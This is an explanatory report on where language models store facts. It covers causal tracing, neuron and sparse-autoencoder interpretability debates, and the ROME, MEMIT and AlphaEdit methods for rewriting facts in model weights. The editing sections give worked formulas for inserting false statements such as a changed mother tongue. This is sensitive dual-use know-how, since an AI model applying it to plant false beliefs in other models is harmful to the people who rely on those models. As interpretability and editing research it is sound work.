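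They begin by finding the layer after which the name needs no more processing. Locking copies the vectors at the name's tokens after a given layer into every later layer, so later layers can use them but can't process the name further. The end point is the earliest layer at which the vectors can be locked with the model still answering "German", which is layer 9 in their illustration.

A second operation, isolating, tests which of the earlier layers matter. It uses activations from a run with another subject, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". Merkel's name passes only through a chosen set of layers, each taking the previous chosen layer's output as its input. The skipped layers get the activations for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

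The search starts from the embeddings and skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the illustration, jumping straight to layer 5 changed the model's output to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserved "German". The next jump reached layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call the resulting set of layers a minimal computation path. They then repeat the search without requiring the path to finish by the original end point, which can reveal an alternative path through deeper layers.

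| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean end point of primary path (layer) | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer (%) | 33.1 | 78.6 |
| Facts with a different alternative path (%) | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean end point of alternative path (layer) | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the embedding layer as a step. Even so, most facts needed several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one MLP layer looks up the whole fact. The evidence for skipping layers is weaker in Llama, where two thirds of the primary paths used every layer up to the end point. A long path doesn't mean that a fact is stored in many places, since some layers may be needed to join "Mer" to "kel" or to convert the result into a form that later layers can use.

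The vector at the end of the path was almost always necessary. When Hochman and colleagues replaced it and everything after it with the vectors for the other subject, more than 99 per cent of the primary paths failed. But it was often not enough. When they gave it to all the later layers but used the other subject's activations in the earlier ones, Llama gave the wrong answer for 44.5 per cent of the facts and Qwen for 56 per cent. One reason is that later words in the prompt had already received information from the name. At least one layer had to pass such information along in about half of Llama's primary paths and 64 per cent of Qwen's. About 15 per cent of all paths needed it from the first layer, which surprised the researchers because the model should not have retrieved the fact by then.

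The alternative paths were partly interchangeable with the primary ones. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative also produced the right answer. Hochman and colleagues consider their count of alternatives a lower bound because their search tries only a small share of the possible combinations.

Their main caveat is that an undisturbed model may never use these alternative paths. The experiments show that the deeper layers can compute the answer when an intervention sends the name through them. In an ordinary run, those layers might contribute nothing to processing the name, or be leftovers from training. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own most recent vector instead of activations for Gates, the average lengths barely changed, but Llama's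 alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93. The results are therefore good evidence that the model has spare capacity, but much weaker evidence about the route it normally takes.

### Components that act together

If a fact depends on several components, testing them one at a time can miss how they interact. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wei and colleagues changed pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) argues that such interactions are inevitable in activation patching. It treats them as a useful warning that a conclusion may depend on the prompt, or that ranking components one by one will miss a mechanism.

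Testing every combination is impractical. DistilGPT2, one of the smallest models that Yan and colleagues studied, has 4,608 MLP neurons by their count, which makes about 10.6 million pairs before anyone considers groups of three. Their method instead gives each component $i$ a setting $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\,h_i'$$

Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component would normally compute from its current input, and $h_i'$ is its activation from a damaged run. A setting of 0 leaves the component's output unchanged, and a setting of 1 replaces it with $h_i'$. Gradient descent adjusts all the settings together to lower the right answer's probability as much as possible. Penalties keep the number of changed components small and push each setting towards 0 or 1.

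On factual prompts in DistilGPT2, neurons chosen jointly did more damage than the same number of neurons with the largest individual effects. Most of the experiments, however, concerned gender bias rather than facts. In one of these, on GPT-2 medium, the joint method chose more neurons from the first layer than the individual ranking, which mostly chose neurons from later layers.

A set of neurons may not store a fact even when disrupting them severely impairs its recall. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly affects the output regardless of the task, so disrupting it would impair recall even if it stored no facts about the subject. Joint tracing improves the search for influential components, but researchers still have to check whether the model can recall other facts when those components are disrupted.

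### The same fact in different words

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, rewording the prompt should not change the location. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KnowledgeDebugger*, using GPT-2 XL and the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence calling the tower the most iconic structure in the city. Two prompts for the Space Needle's location gave layers 18 and 14.

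In both Space Needle prompts, the logit lens ranked "Seattle" among the top ten tokens by layer 3, whereas the trace pointed to layer 14. Benz and colleagues attribute the early ranking to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle". When they moved "downtown" to the beginning of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared early, but the trace still pointed to layer 14.

These are a few examples from an old model, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs proper investigation. The layers also stayed in roughly the same region. The examples still show that a single trace can't reliably identify the one layer where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues' averages over 1,000 facts can have a clear peak even if the peak for each fact moves with the wording.

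### The two sites in diffusion models

The same two sites have also been found in two models that don't generate text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and in two left-to-right models of matching size and depth. All four had an early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token and a late site in attention where the answer appears.

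The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model answered with similar confidence. LLaDA's result is more informative than Dream's because LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, the ordinary model it was paired with, and may have inherited the pattern.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) replaced the subject with the blank symbol used throughout these models' training, instead of adding noise. It divided the indirect effect by the total effect, so a score of 1 means full recovery. Restoring the first nine layers of LLaDA together scored 0.936. Restoring only the attention part of the first layer scored 0.238, restoring only the MLP parts of the next eight layers scored 0.781, and restoring both scored 0.943. No single MLP layer scored much above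 0.03. Recall here depends on a block of layers working together, so a trace could not single out one layer.

When Guo and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, they also saw a peak at the subject tokens in layers 18 to 25. They concluded that it came from adding up many small, redundant contributions. Their conclusion is a reason to be careful in reading any trace based on groups of layers, including Meng and colleagues' MLP results. The peak at the subject tokens is separate from Park and Jo's late site, which is in attention at the answer's position.

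They also found that attention in the first layer kept 84 per cent of its effect when the subject tokens could attend only to the words expressing the relation. The subject's vector in LLaDA therefore depends on the wording of the question almost from the start. In a left-to-right model, this can happen only when the relation comes before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

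### Carrying a fact and storing it

Restoring the final vector at "is" always brings back the full clean probability, but that doesn't mean the model stores Merkel's mother tongue in this activation. A vector restored at the subject after layer 15 also contains the results of all the processing at that position up to then. A large indirect effect shows that the vector carries something the answer needs, but the weights that supplied it could be in any layer up to that point.

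Some of the fact may also be stored in later layers. In 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights paired the subject with the answer. The vector at "kel" might then only need to identify Merkel clearly enough for such a head to supply "German". A trace would still mark the MLP layers at "kel" as important, because the head would depend on their output.

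Meng and colleagues' test with frozen MLP outputs shows that the middle MLP layers are necessary for recall, but not whether they supply the fact or prepare the name for a lookup elsewhere. A trace also doesn't show which weights to change. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly.

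## Reading facts neuron by neuron and feature by feature

A causal trace can identify a layer and a token position, but each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains 14,336 hidden units, or neurons, and the whole model has about 460,000. If every neuron had a recognisable function, a researcher could list the neurons that produce "German" and say what each one contributes. This looked possible in the early 2020s. Around 2023, much of the field gave up on neurons and began training separate models to find better units, but in late 2026 several groups argued that it had given up too soon.

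### A neuron's key and value

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes an MLP layer as a memory with one entry per neuron. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, its row of the first weight matrix, and a value $v_i$, its column of the second. Leaving out constant terms,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The dot product measures how well the input $x$ matches the key. The nonlinear function $f$ turns this product into the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies the value vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

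In Beckmann's Michael Jordan example, suppose two of the numbers in $x$ record whether a name contains "Michael" and whether it contains "Jordan". A neuron with the key $(1, 1)$ adds these two numbers, subtracts a threshold of 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Michael Jordan gives $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the neuron adds half of its value vector, which might point towards "basketball". Michael Smith gives $-0.5$, so the neuron adds nothing.

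Multiplying a neuron's value vector by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with activations, shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) summarises the 2020 finding that keys detect patterns in the input and values represent distributions over the vocabulary.

Most recent models compute the activation as a product of two terms:

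$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first term works as a gate. The second term can have either sign, so the same neuron can add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another. Some researchers study these two directions, or poles, separately.

### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT. They gave the model fill-in-the-blank prompts, estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer, and kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact. They called these knowledge neurons. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *knowledge neurons*, the paper's main practical claim was that once a fact's neurons were located, changing the corresponding MLP weights could update or erase the fact without further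 training.

Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn challenged this in 2024. They found that the same editing methods could change how a model handles grammar, and argued that the neurons encode patterns of words, which are not necessarily knowledge. Testing several wordings does not rule this out, because a neuron could be responding to Merkel's surname, which appears in all of them.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

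Fact Finding, a 2023 project by Neel Nanda and colleagues, made a more thorough attempt to explain recall at the level of neurons. It studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The task is simple, but the model can't do it by adding up what it associates with each part of a name, because Michael Jordan and Michael Smith may play different sports.

The researchers found the same broad stages of recall as Geva and colleagues. After the first few MLP layers, a linear probe could read the sport from the name's vector.

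They could not explain how those MLP layers perform the lookup. One hypothesis was that neurons recognise names directly, like the neuron in the Michael Jordan example. They called another hypothesis hash and lookup. In this account, the first layers scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to every other name's, even when the names share a token, and later layers map that vector to a sport. A layer with random weights could do the scrambling fairly well, so the facts themselves would be stored in the later layers.

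Despite a lot of work, the project did not explain how individual neurons carried out the lookup. Hashing would be one reason for this. A neuron that responds to a scrambled name has a precise role in the computation, but the athletes that activate it may have nothing in common that a person could describe.

### From neurons to learned features

By then many researchers already explained unreadable neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to take part in several. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons. A neuron in such a network may respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in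 2023 Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic then decomposed that model's layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were easier to understand.

It did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a long list of features:

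$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises the SAE for differences between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and for using too many features at once, so it learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to $\hat{x}$. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

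A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore replace the layer's neurons in the computation, whereas an SAE's features only describe the result of that computation.

### What the replacements miss

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared learned features with the original neurons. The SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B explained 70 per cent of the variance in the MLP layer's output, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B explained 59 per cent. A transcoder for Gemma explained 64 per cent. All the neurons together reproduce the output exactly by definition, but the ten most active neurons for each token explained only 16 per cent in Gemma and 24 per cent in Llama. The learned features therefore leave some of the variance unexplained,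 but they explain much more of it than an equally simple selection of neurons.

The missing part can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting prediction quality into computing power. SAEs have changed since then, but the losses still likely include specific facts. The Gemma SAE had about 16,000 features, far too few for every person the model has read about to have one.

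High scores on readability tests may also mean little. One test measures how well a classifier can predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from a few features or neurons. In Llama, SAE features scored 87.9 per cent and ordinary neurons 87.6 per cent, but neurons from a version of Llama with random weights scored 83.7 per cent. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives, a broader version of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

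Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the original layer. They suggest the transcoder may be creating features that the layer doesn't have. But if the layer uses superposition, its real features would be mixtures of neurons and wouldn't match single neurons either, so this result doesn't show which units are the right ones.

Another test edits features to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, and checks whether other attributes, such as its continent, stay the same. For one SAE, the intended attribute changed only 0.2 per cent of the time, which is the main reason the other attributes stayed the same 98.5 per cent of the time.

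Even features with clear labels can be misleading. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two transcoder features that both responded to green things and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for colour codes in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when they asked for green's code.

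Anthropic then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could tell such features apart. For each of ten groups of similar-looking features, Opus ranked the features by how likely they were to affect the model's answer, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that activated each feature, which is how features are usually labelled, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also told which later features each one influences.

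### The case for ordinary neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argues that the field misdiagnosed its original problem. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the first published example of superposition, in which a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron reads the combination back out. When he improved InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

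For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts each pole of a neuron separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

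These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that changing the thresholds changes the figure, and that he would not rely too heavily on any single score.

A neuron with one job can also store many facts. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, including those of its gate. At Allen-Zhu and Li's best rate of 2 bits per parameter, that is enough to store all the invented details of about 500 people. Real neurons may hold much less, but storing only one fact per neuron would waste nearly all of this capacity. On either view, facts almost certainly share neurons, and the disagreement is about whether facts that share a neuron have anything else in common.

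Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then ran more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss, or average prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

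They also grouped each neuron's activations into modes, based on which components drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing it.

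Distinguishing the passages that most activate a neuron from random text is an easy test, and recovering most of the lost performance is better evidence. Neither result shows much about rare facts. Forgetting the birthplace of an obscure person affects very few tokens in a large body of text, so it could leave the average loss almost unchanged.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal experiment on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. In the Qwen3 models, the number rose sixfold.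 A person could not follow a prediction by reading 286,000 neurons, even if each had a clear label.

Tigges and colleagues' own figure also depends on which neurons they counted. They left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent, or to 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together.

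Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that grouping tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. This may not apply to the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

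testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different objection: a description that works on familiar text may fail on exactly the text that safety researchers worry about. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, on gibberish, and on attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. That standard would suit facts well, since a label such as "German politics" adds little to a prompt that already mentions Merkel.

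### The neurons behind eighteen facts

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) tests facts directly in open models. Earlier researchers had mostly judged neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens to translate its value vector into words.

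One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it mixes two unrelated subjects, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. But its effect on the output is the same in both cases, pushing the model towards the word "John". Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it does this by subtracting its value vector.

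Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. The "John" neuron counts as clean by this standard, although it contributes to two facts that share only a name, and removing it would weaken the model's support for both answers.

To trace a fact, Shone and Dunlap switched off more and more of the neurons involved and measured how the probability of the answer's first token fell. 新智元 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts tested, removing the fact required switching off between 44 and 273 neurons. That is at most 0.06 per cent of the model's neurons, but far more than one or two. The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

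The exact counts may overstate how many neurons the model normally relies on, because other components may partly make up for the ones switched off, as Rushing and Nanda found with attention heads. Eighteen facts is also a small sample, and a lower probability for one word doesn't show that the model has lost the fact in every wording. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap examine whether "unlearning" removes knowledge.

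The model's replacement answer is perhaps more informative than the counts. Disrupting the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* led it to name Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The remaining neurons seemed to provide enough information to choose that kind of author. This resembles the attention-only memory of Nichani and colleagues, in which each contribution can have a clear label even though none contains the whole fact.

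### Readable parts and the computation between them

Knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain why it fires for the fourth Gospel. To explain that, a researcher has to work backwards from the neuron's key to the earlier components that match it. Some evidence suggests this is possible with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated an earlier case study using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of transcoders and got similar results.

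Older evidence from image models is less encouraging. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on the main directions in which activations vary. Cammarata's argument about architecture might explain this, since he also found older networks harder to read, but other models may not have neurons as easy to read as the ones in his examples.

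Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on detecting and explaining unwanted behaviour, and on describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons mainly concern urgent safety work, so the decision does not settle whether neurons are readable. For a single fact, a practical alternative to understanding all the neurons that contribute to it is to calculate a change to the weights that makes the model give a different answer.

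## Rewriting one fact in the weights

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) calculates a change to one weight matrix that makes a model give a new answer to one question. Meng and colleagues introduced it together with causal tracing, partly to test the tracing results. If the middle MLP layers store facts about a subject, researchers should be able to write a new fact into one of them.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a linear associative memory. The key is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters $W$, and the value is the vector that $W$ returns, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A single fact can therefore involve every neuron in the layer, unlike in the view of an MLP layer as a memory with one entry per neuron.

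### Finding the key and the value

Suppose someone wants a model to answer that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is Swedish. They first need the key that the layer receives for Merkel, so they run the model on text ending with her name and save the neuron activations at the last token, "kel". These activations vary with the words before the name, so Meng and colleagues compute the key $k_*$ by averaging them over 50 short random openings, which they generate with the model.

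This key stands for Merkel alone, not for Merkel and mother tongue together, so the value has to supply both the relation and the new answer. There is no list of such values to consult, and Meng and colleagues search for one by gradient descent. They replace the layer's output at "kel" with a trial vector $z$ and adjust $z$, without changing any weights, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\bigr).$$

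Here $p$ is the prompt about her mother tongue, the $x_j$ are random openings, $o^*$ is "Swedish" and $p'$ is the prompt "Angela Merkel is a". $P$ denotes the original model's probabilities and $P_z$ the probabilities with $z$ in place. The first term falls as "Swedish" becomes more probable. The second measures how much $z$ changes the model's continuations of $p'$, which discourages vectors that change how the model describes her in general. In practice, a constant weights the second term. The value $v_*$ is the vector this search reaches after at most 25 steps.

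### Inserting the pair

The last step is to change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and does as little as possible to everything else. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training made $W$ the matrix with the smallest total squared error on these pairs, which means that

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}.$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ should also have the smallest possible error on the old pairs, but subject to the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Handling that condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a column vector $\Lambda$, adds one term:

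$$\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Solving for $\hat W$, and choosing $\Lambda$ so that the condition holds, gives the ROME update:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The column $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between what the layer should return for Merkel and what it returns now. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$ determines how much of that difference the edit adds to the layer's output for each key. Merkel's key gets all of it, and any other key gets a share proportional to its dot product with $C^{-1}k_*$, so a key at right angles to that vector gets none.

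Training probably doesn't leave an MLP matrix at a least-squares optimum, but the update has a second justification that doesn't need this assumption. Of all the changes that make $W$ return $v_*$ for $k_*$, it alters the layer's outputs for the old keys least, in total squared size. Its weak point is $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from the activations on 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text because nobody has a list of the keys a trained model uses.

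### A worked edit

The two-fact memory from the mathematical models shows what $C$ does. In that memory, $v_1$ stands for German and $v_2$ for French. Merkel's key, $k_1 = (1, 0)$, returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, and Daniel Ceccaldi's, $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, returns $0.6\,v_1 + v_2$. The new value $v_3$, for "Swedish", has length one and is at right angles to $v_1$ and $v_2$.

Suppose the editor ignores the other keys and sets $C$ to the identity matrix. The row in the update is then just $k_1$, which overlaps with Ceccaldi's key by 0.6, so he receives 0.6 of Merkel's correction:

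$$\hat W k_2 = 0.6\,v_1 + v_2 + 0.6\,(v_3 - v_1 - 0.6\,v_2) = 0.64\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_3$$

Merkel's lookup returns exactly $v_3$, as intended. Ceccaldi's lookup still favors French as his mother tongue, but French's lead has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04, and a little crosstalk from a third fact could change his result to Swedish too.

Now suppose the editor computes $C$ from both keys:

$$C = k_1k_1^{\top} + k_2k_2^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

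The dot product of $(1, -0.75)$ with Ceccaldi's key is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so the correction adds nothing to his lookup, which still returns $0.6\,v_1 + v_2$. Merkel's key has a dot product of 1 with the same vector, so her lookup again returns $v_3$.

With the three values as coordinate axes, the matrix before and after this edit is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \\ 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

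The edit changed all six weights but only one of the two facts. Someone comparing the two matrices weight by weight could not easily tell which fact changed.

The example is easier than a real edit, since two keys in two dimensions always leave a direction that affects one and not the other. A real layer's keys have thousands of dimensions, but a sample of 100,000 keys can span that whole space, leaving no direction that affects none of them. Using $C$ then gives a compromise that changes the layer's outputs least for the keys most like those in the sample.

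### Scoring an edit

Most tests of editing use CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built to evaluate ROME. One of them places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. The tests have three standard scores.

The efficacy score, or success, is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one, given the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score, or generalisation, makes the same comparison with reworded prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The neighbourhood score, or locality or specificity, uses other subjects that share the original answer. For example, the Turkish Red Crescent also has its headquarters in Ankara, and the model passes if it still gives Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow. Researchers often combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if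 any of them is low.

No single score is enough to judge an edit. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on each new statement in the ordinary way, every edit succeeded, but the model had learned to give the new answer for almost anyone and got nearly 90 per cent of the neighbourhood prompts wrong.

These scores are lenient because they compare only two words. If the model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 2 per cent and "Ankara" 1 per cent, "Glasgow" counts as a success. A model so damaged that it chose between the two words at random would score about 50 on all three. Park and Jo use a stricter version that checks which answer the model generates.

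### MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it repeatedly to the same matrix in GPT-J and found that it worked well for up to 10 edits but started to degrade at 32. They built a successor, MEMIT, to write thousands of facts at once.

MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways. First, it solves for all the new facts together and does not require any of them to hold exactly. Let $K_1$ contain the new keys, and let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ contain the corresponding gaps between the desired and current values. Minimising the total squared error over the old and new pairs gives

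$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^{\top}\right].$$

The expectation is an average over keys from ordinary text. The constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000, is in effect the number of old keys that the layer must still map to their old values.

Applying this formula to Merkel, with the $C$ of the worked example as $C_0$, makes exactly half the correction. German and Swedish then tie at 0.5, because $C_0$ still includes her old fact among those to preserve. Dividing $C_0$ by ten raises the correction to 91 per cent. Because the formula corrects facts only partially, its edits hold up less well under rewording than ROME's when there are few edits, although ROME's disturb neighbouring facts slightly more.

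Second, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, the researchers chose layers 3 to 8, counting from zero, because causal tracing showed that their MLPs mattered for recall. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit because the edit changes the keys in the layers above.

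After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored about 50 on efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood, no better than choosing at random. MEMIT scored 98.9 on efficacy and 88.6 on paraphrase. Its neighbourhood score was 73.7, down from 83.5 before any editing, so the edits did some harm to nearby facts.

### AlphaEdit

MEMIT writes a large batch of edits well, but people maintaining a model would more likely make corrections as they come up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J by making edits one after another. It reports that GPT-J forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, but that neighbourhood scores fell continuously with both methods.

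Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, trace this decline to the compromise in MEMIT's formula. Each edit trades some error on old facts for success on new ones, and the errors add up. AlphaEdit removes the trade-off by allowing only changes that leave the preserved keys' outputs as they were. If the columns of $K_0$ are those keys, the change $\Delta$ has to satisfy

$$\Delta K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0.$$

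To find such changes, Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0K_0^{\top}$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and split the space of keys into its principal directions. They discard every direction that the sample uses appreciably, meaning those with an eigenvalue above 0.01. A matrix $P$ projects any vector onto the directions that are left. The update becomes

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1},$$

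where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits don't overwrite them. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

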